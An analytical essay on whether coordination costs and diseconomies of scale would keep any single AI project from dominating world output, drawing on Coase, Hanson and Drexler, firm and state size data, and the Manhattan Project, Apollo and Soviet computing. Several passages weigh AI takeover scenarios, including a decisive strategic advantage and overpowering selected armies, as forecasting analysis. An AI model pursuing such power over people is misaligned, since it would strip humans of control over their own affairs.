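# Coordination costs and diseconomies of scale as limits on a dominant AI project

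## The claim to be judged and the ideas it rests on

A dominant AI project is a single organisation, whether a company or a state, whose AI gives it most of world output or the power to overrule everyone else. No such project exists, and forecasters disagree about whether one could. Part of the disagreement is about the effects of size. Managers of a large organisation have to pass on information, supervise people and repair the mistakes of units that did not know what the others were doing, and the costs of this work are called coordination costs. An organisation has diseconomies of scale when its cost per unit of output rises as it grows. A forecaster has to judge whether costs of this kind would stop a single AI project from growing until it became dominant.

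The argument that they would stop it is an analogy with firms and states:

1. Size premise: no firm or state has ever captured most of world output.
2. Cause premise: rising internal costs are a main reason for this.
3. Transfer premise: an AI project would bear those costs too.
4. Conclusion: so expect several powerful AI projects, and no dominant one.

The size premise is the easiest to check, since it only requires comparing the largest firms and states with world output. Checking the cause premise requires cases in which somebody tried to run something enormous from one centre, and the obvious ones are the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Soviet attempts to plan an economy by computer. Most of the dispute is about the transfer premise. Testing it means separating the internal costs (passing information, conflicting interests and the load on a central decision-maker) and asking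 how AI changes each. Experiments with teams of AI agents, the returns to adding researchers to one project, and the physical limits on a single computing system are also relevant. The conclusion may not follow even if all three premises are true, because a project of modest size might still leave its rivals far behind. Whether it follows depends partly on how fast departing staff erode a project's lead and how easily rivals can cooperate.

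### Coase's boundary of the firm

In the 1930s economists commonly described production as coordinated by prices, with nobody in charge. The British economist Ronald Coase noticed that this description fits badly inside a company, where a worker changes departments because a manager has ordered it. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that companies exist because using the market is costly. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. Someone who wants a service over a long period also cannot say in advance exactly what he will want done. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding, agreeing and enforcing a deal with an outside party. An employer avoids many of them with one contract, under which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

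Coase asked why, if organising saves money, one big firm does not produce everything, and he offered three possible answers. Each additional transaction may cost more to organise than the last. The person in charge may make more mistakes as transactions multiply, and use people and materials less well. And a large firm may have to pay more for what it hires, for instance if people would rather run a small business than a department of a big one. He linked the first two to what economists already called "diminishing returns to management". A firm grows until it reaches its boundary, the point where organising one more transaction inside costs as much as making the same deal on the market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it.

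In an invented example of the rule, a furniture maker needs five jobs done: upholstery, varnishing, delivery, bookkeeping and advertising. The work costs the same whoever does it, so only the cost of arranging it matters. Arranging each job with an outside supplier costs 10. Arranging the first job in-house costs 4, and each further job costs 2 more than the one before, because the owner has less attention to spare.

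| Jobs kept inside | Cost of arranging these | Cost of arranging the rest outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| 4 | 28 | 10 | 38 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The owner does best by keeping three or four jobs inside and buying the rest, even though doing every job inside costs less than buying them all. The fourth job is the boundary because it costs 10 either way. In general, if the *n*th job costs *a* + *bn* to arrange inside and *m* to arrange outside, the boundary is at *n* = (*m* − *a*)/*b*, which here is (10 − 2)/2 = 4.

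If the inside costs halve, so that *a* and *b* are both 1, the boundary moves from 4 jobs to 9. If the outside cost also halves, to 5, the boundary moves back to 4, and if the outside cost falls to 3, the firm shrinks to two jobs. Coase noted in a footnote about the telephone that most inventions change both kinds of cost, and that whether firms grow or shrink depends on which kind falls further. AI could therefore make organisations easier to run without making them larger.

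If *b* falls to zero, the hundredth job is as easy to arrange inside the firm as the first. If inside costs also start out below outside ones, the firm has no boundary and keeps absorbing jobs until none are left. A very small *b* would have nearly the same effect if it put the boundary beyond the size of the world economy. The strongest claims about AI concern *b*. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI, has argued that copies of one AI model (separate running instances with the same trained parameters) would avoid much of the cost that conflicting interests impose on human organisations.

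Coase measured none of these quantities. He expected internal costs to rise because a firm's transactions tend to become more varied or more geographically dispersed as it grows. This is plausible, but it leaves open how fast costs rise. He also pointed out that some transactions might be cheaper on the market whatever the firm's size, and that a single firm could still organise everything else. So buying chips and electricity from others does not by itself mean that an AI project has reached a limit on its dominance.

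Diseconomies of scale are easily confused with two related ideas. Economies of scale are the opposite, a cost per unit that falls as an organisation grows, as when a publisher spreads the cost of writing a textbook over more copies. Most organisations have both economies and diseconomies of scale, and the balance between them determines how large they get. Diminishing returns arise when an organisation adds more of one input while the others stay fixed. A bakery with one oven gains less from its fifth baker than from its second, because the bakers queue for the oven. Opening another bakery with its own oven and bakers removes the queue. The business would have a diseconomy of scale only if a loaf cost more to make in twenty bakeries under one head office than in twenty independent ones.

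Coase's "diminishing returns to management" connects the two, with management in place of the oven. A firm can add more of every input except the person who makes the final decisions, so the return to the other inputs falls and unit costs rise. Much of the disagreement about the transfer premise is over whether a project could duplicate that person if the person were an AI.

### Hanson's analogy and Drexler's services

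The economist Robin Hanson applied these ideas to AI forecasting in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). He began with Marx and Engels, who predicted that under capitalism one main monopolist would control each industry, and that the monopolists would then merge into a few firms that ran everything. Many people found this plausible, and many still do. Hanson says most scholars no longer expect even unregulated firms to become huge, and he credits research on what makes firms large or small, including the "make versus buy" decision. It makes sense for a firm to make something itself if the work needs tight coordination with the firm's core choices, or if the firm cannot easily write a useful contract for it with an outsider. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

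Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of ignoring all of this. He says they picture future AI as "a glorious new shiny unified thing" to which the history of business and software does not apply. In his view, they repeat two old errors by overestimating how easy it is to build a huge firm and how easy it is to build a large program with little internal structure.

The charge is fair against anyone who has not considered the question. But the failed prediction is much better evidence for the size premise than for the cause premise, and Hanson gives no figures for either. Something other than internal coordination costs, such as the threat of force, may have kept firms from taking over. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this possibility in an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in the session that Katja Grace (2014) opened with *Superintelligence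 7*. He thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that such a firm could steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. If the threat of force is what limits firms, an AI project would not escape that limit just by coordinating well internally, but it would escape if it could resist force, however badly it was managed.

Hanson was responding to *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report by Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler (2019) pictured a large collection of AI services, each performing a bounded task such as translation or engineering design, rather than the single self-improving superintelligent agent that writers on AI risk had mostly imagined. Some of the services would develop new ones, so the collection as a whole could do whatever a general agent could.

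Drexler's main reason was the division of labour. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations have little knowledge in common, so people learn and practise them in parallel. Drexler saw little to gain from merging them in a machine, because a single opaque system that did all four would only reproduce the divisions inside itself. He pointed to a translation model by Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in which one component sends fragments of a sentence to a few of the model's thousands of "expert" networks. The experts all started with the same architecture and specialised during training, without anyone assigning them specialities.

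This is decent evidence for division of labour inside AI systems, but Hanson's analogy depends on division of *ownership*. One company can own every service, just as one company can own every department of a store. Drexler distinguished the two kinds of division. He wrote that automated AI research is compatible with many independent groups and also with strong centralisation, and that rapid progress built on proprietary tools could open wide gaps between competitors. He also described what amounts to an economy of scale, in which a developer of self-driving cars can pool the experience of its whole fleet, millions of miles a day, and train every car on it.

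Drexler's critics attacked the division of labour itself. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, noted that in computer vision and language processing, systems with a more structured design had lost to single networks once engineers could train one network on a whole task, from raw input to final output. The same seemed to be happening in robotics. Shah expected services to arrive first, but he thought a single general agent would outperform the combined services at most tasks once somebody could build one. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, thought Drexler's ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. In the passages that Hanson quotes, Ngo objected that many complex tasks do not split into separable parts, and that services which need similar faculties would work more efficiently as one system. Hanson replied that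 even the best learning systems of the day had a lot of structure, and that systems of much wider scope would need a lot more.

Events since 2019 have favoured Shah on the breadth of a single system. One large language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, although companies still adapt such models to particular jobs. This matters less for the analogy than it may seem. A unified system needs less coordination between components, but a project running a million copies of it might still have to coordinate the copies, and several rival projects could each own a unified system.

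### Two meanings of dominance

So far "dominant" has meant either having a majority of world output or having what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world if it chose to. What counts as a decisive strategic advantage depends on the circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Drexler makes a similar point when he separates capabilities that are enormous by present standards, which several projects could have at once, from capabilities that exceed those of the rest of the world combined, which only one could have.

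A project could also have such a lead and not use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that keep human powers from exploiting a lead, such as unwillingness to risk everything they have for a 50% chance of doubling it, would not restrain an artificial system.

Internal costs matter most directly to the claim that a project could produce a majority of output. Output is usually measured as value added, an organisation's sales minus what it bought from others, so work that a project contracts out does not count towards its share. To pass one half by ordinary growth, the project would have to take on a vast range of activities itself, and so face the rising costs that Coase described. Christiano imagined an exception, in which the resources that matter change abruptly and a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself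 holding 90%. Its share would grow nine-thousandfold without giving it any more activities to manage. He thought such a change unlikely, especially if people saw it coming.

Internal costs are less directly linked to a decisive strategic advantage. The reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Diego Caleiro, a participant, objected that this figure was too high, because a project would not need half of the world economy if it could overpower a well-chosen fraction of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that a 10,000-fold gain would give the team a modest share of world output, and a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI seemed better suited to production than to war, which needs heavy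 investment in personnel and equipment. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would tend to produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise.

Another participant, Joshua Fox, cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others replied that disease had helped the Spaniards and that many local rebels had joined them. If so, the conquests are weak evidence for the power of superior technology but still good evidence that a conqueror can be small. In Coase's terms, Cortés got most of his army from outside instead of building it himself. An AI project that relied on outside allies, or that needed a lead only in some critical field such as software hacking or weapons research, might get what it wanted while still well below the size at which coordination costs would limit its growth.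 Diseconomies of scale would hinder it only if they slowed its work in that field more than they slowed its rivals, or if the field demanded an organisation too large for it to run.

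## Measuring how large firms and states have become

To check the size premise, one divides an organisation's value added by gross world product, which is the total value added of everyone on Earth. Most published comparisons use revenue instead, which counts the same goods several times. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells bread for $4. Their revenues add up to $7, but together they produced only $4 worth of bread. Their value added is $1, $1 and $2, which adds up to $4.

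### The largest companies

The world's 500 largest companies had combined revenue of $43.1 trillion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That is 37% of that year's world GDP of $118 trillion, a World Bank figure cited in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Fortune also describes the revenue as more than a third of world GDP, but a Fortune press release about the same list incorrectly gives the share as two-thirds.

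The 500 companies' share of world output may be about a tenth, rather than 37%. This is a rough estimate of their value added, which also equals what they pay their staff, owners, lenders and tax collectors, plus the wear on their equipment. The companies made $3.4 trillion in profit and employed 70.2 million people, about 2% of the world's workers. If the average employee cost $60,000, which is a guess, pay and profit together came to $7.6 trillion, or about 6% of world output. Taxes, interest and depreciation might bring the total to a tenth.

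A single company's share of world GDP is easier to estimate by starting from what it buys. Walmart's annual report for the year to January 2025 gives revenue of $681 billion, of which about $512 billion went on the goods it sold, leaving a quarter. Reporter.gr's *Οι 30 μεγαλύτερες εταιρείες του κόσμου βάσει εσόδων το 2026* (2026) gives Walmart's revenue as $713 billion, or 0.6% of world GDP. A quarter of that is about $180 billion, or 0.15%. Revenue therefore overstates Walmart's share at least fourfold, and by more once its purchases of electricity, advertising and transport are also subtracted.

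Amazon had slightly more revenue, $717 billion. In 2024 it kept about half its revenue after subtracting what it books as cost of sales, because it resells less than Walmart and earns more from cloud computing and advertising. On that basis its share is around 0.3%. This measure can also change how companies rank. Saudi Aramco's revenue was only $446 billion, but it may well produce more than Walmart because it pumps the oil it sells.

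Comparing a company's market value with GDP is also misleading, because market value reflects all the profits that investors expect in future, while GDP covers one year's production. Nvidia, the chip designer, became the first company worth $4 trillion, but by revenue it was only the sixteenth-largest American company in Fortune's ranking.

### The leading AI developers

AI developers rent most of their computers, so revenue is a misleading measure of their size too. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports, from the company's filing for an initial public offering, that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. American rules require full-year accounts in such a filing to be audited, but not figures for part of a year.

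Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and spending of $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure. Nearly all of that spending goes to suppliers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists cloud fees, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy bills. Subtracting the spending from revenue leaves $7.1 billion for the quarter, or about $28 billion a year. This figure is still too high, because Anthropic also pays a cut to the cloud companies that resell Claude.

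The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, of which close to half went to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid this one supplier more than it received from all its customers, so its value added, on the simple definition, was below zero. National statisticians would calculate a higher figure for any AI developer, because they count research and software that a company makes for its own use as output.

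| Company and period | Revenue per year | Share of world GDP by revenue | Rough value added per year | Share of world output | Status of revenue figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | $717bn | 0.61% | $350bn | 0.3% | annual accounts |
| Walmart, latest year | $713bn | 0.60% | $180bn | 0.15% | annual accounts |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, times four | $68bn | 0.06% | $28bn | 0.02% | filed, part-year |
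| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026, times four | $40bn | 0.03% | unknown | unknown | reported, unnamed source |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13bn | 0.01% | below zero | below zero | audited, but leaked |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed source for OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The figure is not quite comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Measuring value added instead would remove this difference, since it excludes the partner's cut under either method.

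A firm's small share of world output today is poor evidence that its share will stay small. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, so its latest quarter represents growth of about 1,600-fold in less than three years. To produce half of today's world output, it would have to increase its value added about 2,000-fold, or double it eleven times. The two increases are similar in proportion, but Anthropic grew by selling software into a market that hardly existed before, and further growth on this scale would take it into farming, construction and medicine. Growth has also slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no change in OpenAI's annual rate over two months.

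### The largest organisations in history

Standard Oil, the usual example of a monopoly, controlled about 90% of American oil refining around 1880, but refining was a small industry. The 1900 census valued the products of every refinery in the country at about $124 million, which was less than 1% of American output. A company can therefore dominate its industry and still be a tiny part of the economy.

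The British East India Company came closer to dominance because it governed territory. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 and ruled much of India. In *The World Economy* (2001), the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that India produced about 16% of world output in 1820. The Company taxed much of that output. If it had collected a tenth of India's output, it would have received 1.6% of world output, several times Amazon's share. This could be counted as either a company's share or a state's.

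States have grown far larger than any ordinary company:

| State | Year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1820 | 33% |
| United Kingdom and India | 1870 | 21% |
| United States | 1950 | 27% |
| United States | 2025 | 26% at market exchange rates, 15% at purchasing power |

The first three rows are Maddison's estimates. He valued output at purchasing power parity, so a haircut in Delhi counts for as much as the same haircut in London. At market exchange rates, the Delhi haircut would count for much less, and poor countries' shares would be smaller. The choice greatly affects the British Empire's share, because more than half of its 21% was Indian. The figure for China rests on sparse records of incomes in 1820, and later researchers have disputed Maddison's estimates of them.

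The United States probably produced less than half the world's output in 1945, even though the war had ruined much of Europe and Japan. People often put the figure at half, which is plausible for manufacturing. The size premise therefore holds under every reasonable estimate, but by a much narrower margin for states than for firms. The largest state reached about a third of world output, while the largest ordinary company has stayed well below 1%.

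### The distribution of firm sizes and the rise in concentration

In *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (2001), Robert Axtell used census data on about 5.5 million American firms in 1997 and found that the proportion with at least *s* employees falls roughly as 1/*s*^1.06. Firms with at least 1,000 employees are about a twelfth as common as firms with at least 100, and firms with at least 10,000 are rarer again by about the same factor. No typical firm size appears anywhere in the range. If organisations became steadily more expensive to run as they grew, firms should instead become scarce very quickly beyond some size.

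This pattern can arise when large firms grow, on average, by the same percentage each year as small ones, provided that something keeps the smallest from shrinking to nothing. That counts somewhat against the view that internal costs constrain firms more and more as they grow. It does not refute the view, because the firms that became large may be the ones with unusually low internal costs.

Axtell's curve also predicts that the largest of 5.5 million firms would have about 5.5 million^(1/1.06) employees, or roughly 2.3 million, which is 2% of the workforce he studied. Walmart, the largest private employer at the time, had fewer than a million. The largest firms may therefore be slightly smaller than the curve predicts, though a single company is weak evidence. The calculation also shows that even without any special barrier to size, there would usually be no dominant firm.

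Concentration, the share of business that goes to the biggest firms, has been rising for a long time. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann, 2024) used American tax statistics to show that the largest 1% of corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% in 2018. The share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Concentration rose more in industries that were investing more heavily in research and information technology.

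David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2020) found in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that sales also became more concentrated within industries. Between 1982 and 2012, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from 38% to 43% in the average American manufacturing industry, and from about 15% to 30% in retail. They attribute this to customers moving towards the most productive firms.

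Neither result means that one firm is pulling away from the rest. There are far more corporations than in the 1930s, and the top 1% now contains tens of thousands. General Motors, the largest American company in 1954, had revenue equal to 2.5% of US GDP. Amazon's is now about 2.3%. The largest company's revenue is therefore about the same share of GDP as it was seventy years ago, even though concentration has risen and computers have become cheaper.

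### A model of the number of states

Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore's *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997) explains why there are many states with a simple model. In the model, people are evenly spaced along a line of length 1, and a person's position represents both where he lives and what he wants from government. Each nation needs one government, which costs *k* however many people it serves. A person at distance *l* from the government gets a benefit of *g*(1 − *al*) from it, where *g* is the benefit at distance zero and *a* measures how much people dislike a distant government.

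Divide the line into *N* equal nations, with each government in the middle of its territory. Every nation then has length 1/*N*, nobody lives further than 1/(2*N*) from the government, and the average distance is 1/(4*N*). The total cost to the world is

*Nk* + *ga*/(4*N*).

The first term is the cost of running *N* governments, and the second is the benefit that people lose to distance. Adding nations raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, so the efficient number of nations is *N* = √(*ga*/4*k*).

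Suppose *k* is 1 and *g* is 100. The table shows what happens as *a* falls.

| Distaste for distance, *a* | Efficient number of nations |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 0.16 | 2 |
| below 0.08 | 1 |

Because of the square root, large changes in *a* have modest effects. A fourfold fall only halves the number of nations, and going from ten nations to one takes a fiftyfold fall. (The last row comes from comparing total costs directly, since the number of nations has to be whole.) To go from about 195 nations to one, *a* would have to fall by a factor of around 19,000, or *k* would have to rise by as much.

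In Alesina and Spolaore's model, the cost *k* of running a government is the same for a village and for the whole world, so administration has no diseconomy of scale. Differences in what people want are enough to produce a world of many states. Anyone who cites the number of states as evidence of coordination costs has to explain why this simpler account is wrong.

*N* is also only the number of nations that would be best for everyone. If people can vote to redraw borders, Alesina and Spolaore expect too many nations to form, √(*ga*/2*k*) of them, because people near a border ignore part of the cost of an extra government. Rulers who can ignore most of their subjects create too few. An AI project that could hold territory without anyone's consent would have little reason to care about *a*.

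The model can explain why cheaper communication did not produce larger states. *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* (Alesina, Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg, 2000) counts 74 independent countries in 1946 and 192 in 1995. It argues that freer trade reduced the advantage of a large home market, so small regions had less to lose by seceding. This resembles Coase's point that a firm's boundary depends on costs outside the firm as well as inside it.

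### What else keeps firms and states small

The cause premise is much harder to support from this record, since coordination costs are only one of several things that could have limited size. The US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and took over its government of India in 1858. We cannot know how far either company would have grown without state intervention. Standard Oil is the more informative case because its share of refining had already fallen well below 90% by 1911, but that happened as rivals opened new oil fields, which is a different problem from bad management.

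Demand also limits growth. Once a refiner has every customer for kerosene, it can grow only by entering other businesses, where it may have no advantage. Financing can also limit growth. Sacra reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, against $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. However well it is managed, Anthropic can keep growing only while customers and investors supply the difference.

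For states, the standard explanation is military balancing, in which weaker states join forces against the strongest. The historical support is mixed. William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, studied eight international systems over more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. Single powers often came to dominate the world they knew, as Qin did in China. Wohlforth and colleagues gave more weight to whether a conqueror could absorb and administer what it took, and to whether new powers appeared at the edge of the system. The first factor is close to a coordination cost and is probably the best support in this literature for the cause premise.

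Chinese state companies offer a cleaner comparison, because their owner has no antitrust authority to fear. The government owns State Grid, China National Petroleum, Sinopec and China State Construction, whose revenues in Reporter.gr's list add up to $1.6 trillion, more than twice Amazon's, but it has not merged them. This suggests high internal costs only weakly, since the government may want competition or see no benefit in a merger. The example also shows that one owner can control far more than any single management team runs, and a dominant AI project might do the same.

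Information technology may have raised concentration by making large firms easier to coordinate. If so, coordination costs were holding firms back, and AI might loosen that limit further. But software also brings economies of scale, which would favour large firms even if coordination were no easier than before. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann lean towards this second explanation. The stable size of the largest company suggests that neither effect has yet done much to produce a single giant firm.

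### How much weight the base rate can bear

Laplace's rule of succession can turn "it has never happened" into a probability. It estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), after *s* successes in *n* trials. With no successes among 500 large companies, the estimate is 0.2%. But these companies all faced similar laws, similar technology and one another, so they are nowhere near 500 independent trials. Someone who thinks AI belongs with farming and industrialisation has two trials with no successes, and gets 25%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about which group AI belongs to, which the rule does not determine.

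Britain led industrialisation, and on Maddison's estimates its share of world output, excluding its colonies, rose from about 5% in 1820 to 9% in 1870. That is a large gain for fifty years, but 9% is still far from a majority. Forecasters who expect AI to let one country gain much more than that need a reason, such as much faster growth or much slower imitation by other countries.

The record gives good reason to start with a very low probability that a company that grows by selling things will produce most of world output. The starting probability should be higher for a state, since one may already have produced a third of world output. The record is much weaker evidence about the power to overrule everyone else. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, while producing well under half of world output.

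## Testing the claim on the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Soviet computing

The Manhattan Project, in which one general controlled nearly all the money, produced the American atomic monopoly. The Apollo programme is the other famous success, and Soviet attempts to plan an economy by computer are the usual example of failure. The three cases can be compared on who controlled the resources, how the work was divided, where coordination broke down, and whether any lead lasted.

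### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942 with little interference. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the work. The project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, about fifteen times an early estimate of $148 million for the first three years. In its peak year it accounted for 0.4% of US GDP and 1% of federal spending. About 125,000 people worked on it in mid-1944, roughly two-thirds of them in construction.

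Most people on the Manhattan Project worked for contractors. DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford that made plutonium, Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Groves had one budget and one goal, but he bought much of the management from organisations that already had it. In Coase's terms, he kept the choice of goal within his own organisation and contracted out much of the rest.

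This had benefits that a tighter hierarchy might have lost. The physicists' design for the Hanford reactors had about 1,500 fuel channels, and DuPont's cautious engineers added some 500 more. When the first reactor started in September 1944, it shut itself down because a fission product was absorbing too many neutrons. Loading the spare channels with uranium solved the problem.

Groves also paid to make two bomb fuels, plutonium and enriched uranium, and to enrich uranium by several methods, because nobody knew which would work. Rival companies would also have tried several methods, but Groves could combine the results. By 1945 the uranium plants worked in series, each feeding partly enriched material to the next. Groves could also change direction quickly. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that Hanford's plutonium would go off too early in the simplest type of bomb, and the director,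 Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the laboratory around a different design within weeks.

The worst coordination failures came from secrecy. Groves wanted each worker to know only what his own job required. The Navy had been developing another enrichment method, but the Army and Navy shared so little information that Groves did not adopt it until mid-1944. He later wrote that he should have started sooner and built a bigger plant. In his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the staff storing uranium at Oak Ridge knew how much a bomb needed, but nobody had told them that much less could start an accidental chain reaction in a wet solution.

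Feynman also described a group of technicians who ran calculations at Los Alamos. They finished three problems in nine months while nobody would tell them what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months, a ninefold increase in speed. These figures are Feynman's recollection, not measurements, and part of the gain came from a method of running several problems at once. But the technicians helped invent the improvements, which they could hardly have done without understanding the work.

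The secrecy did not protect the American lead for long. In August 1949, four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely copied the American plutonium design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets the details.

Four years might still have been long enough to exploit the monopoly. The United States did not, partly because it had few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg published declassified figures showing nine in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948, all of which needed days of assembly before use. The Soviet army was in the middle of Europe, and most American soldiers had gone home. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war, although some people urged them to threaten one while they could. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. Coordination costs played only a small part in any of them, mainly because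 bomb production slowed after the war as staff left.

### Apollo and the Soviet lunar programme

Apollo cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973, about four and a half times as much as the Manhattan Project after adjusting for inflation. Its peak share of GDP was the same, 0.4%, but its share of federal spending was higher, at 2.2%. NASA's programmes as a whole employed about 410,000 people in 1965. Only about 34,000 of them worked for NASA itself, and the rest worked for companies and universities.

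NASA could divide the work among so many organisations partly because of the flight plan it chose in 1962. A small lander would separate from the main spacecraft in lunar orbit, go down to the surface and return. North American Aviation could therefore build the main spacecraft while Grumman built the lander. Their engineers could work mostly separately as long as they agreed on the points where the two craft met, such as the docking hatch.

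Agreeing on these points still took a lot of management. NASA borrowed methods from the Air Force's missile programmes and brought in General Samuel Phillips, who had run one of them. Under these methods, an engineer who wanted to change a part first needed approval from a board, which checked how the change would affect connecting parts, cost and schedule. The boards were themselves a coordination cost, but NASA accepted the paperwork and delay because an unnoticed mismatch could kill a crew.

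A mismatch between electrical parts led to the explosion on Apollo 13. In 1965 North American told the company making Apollo's oxygen tanks that launch-pad equipment would supply their heaters with 65 volts instead of 28. The company changed the heaters but kept safety switches designed for 28 volts, and nobody there, at North American or at NASA noticed. During a test before the 1970 flight, the switches fused shut and the heater damaged nearby wiring. The tank exploded on the way to the Moon. The engineers at all three organisations were competent and none of them wanted the tank to fail, so this was purely a failure of communication, a problem that would remain even if everyone in an organisation had the same aims.

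The Soviet lunar programme was in some ways less centralised than NASA's. Separate design bureaus competed for the work and for the favour of party leaders. Vladimir Chelomei's bureau was preparing a flight around the Moon while Sergei Korolev's worked on a landing. Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines, fell out with Korolev over fuel and refused to build the engines Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer, and ended up with thirty fairly small engines on his rocket's first stage. The rocket was launched four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed each time.

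The quarrels were only part of the cause. The program also had problems that a single strong manager would have faced. The Soviet government approved a landing only in 1964, three years after the United States, and spent much less. It also never paid for a stand to test the whole first stage.

Apollo's lead lasted in the sense that nobody else has landed people on the Moon. But the Soviet Union stopped trying, and the United States ended the landings in 1972. A lead is easy to keep when rivals see little use in catching up, which is unlikely to be true of advanced AI.

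### Soviet computers and the OGAS network

The Soviet Union was far behind in civilian computing. According to the CIA Office of Economic Research's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), it made about 1,300 digital computers in 1972, while the United States made more than 20,000. A widely used Soviet machine, the Minsk-32, ran an average of 20 hours before failing.

Soviet machines were also incompatible with one another. For example, they differed in the size of a byte, the group of binary digits that a computer typically uses for one letter. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, a byte had six digits on the BESM-6, the most advanced Soviet computer, seven on the Minsk-32, and eight on IBM's machines. A program written for one design was therefore little use on another. Even owners of the same model often could not share programs, because individual machines differed.

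The government's remedy was to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that all ran the same programs. The official history dates the decision to December 1969, but Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, says that a senior official had leaked it to the journal at least five years earlier. The Soviet version was called Ryad ("row"). Copying a proven design would save development work and give Soviet users access to IBM's large stock of software. Five East European countries joined reluctantly because they had their own plans, and several had licences to make Western-style machines that were incompatible with the new standard.

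By 1973 Ryad was at least three years late. The CIA's analysts thought the planners had counted on making 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, and expected only a few hundred. Soviet sources put the number of people involved at 300,000, when the whole American computer industry employed 172,000. A Soviet official had estimated the development cost at 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, against about $5 billion for IBM's original. (The official rate probably flattered the rouble, so the comparison of costs is loose.)

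The Office of Economic Research blamed the Soviet lag in computing on shortages of good components, outdated production methods and, "above all", a lack of direction and coordination. Institutes and ministries duplicated one another's research, and the analysts knew of no single authority responsible for coordinating them. The analysts were observing from outside the Soviet Union, and Soviet-bloc factories later made thousands of Ryad computers. But Ryad copied an old IBM series, and IBM had already introduced a better one by 1973, so the copying committed the Soviet industry to staying behind.

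The most ambitious project was the All-State Automated System, or OGAS, a computer network for managing the whole economy. Its main advocate, the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, went to present it to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, in 1970. He expected support from the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, but The Calvert Journal reports that both their chairs were empty. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, then pushed through a counterproposal to install computers at important production centres without linking them.

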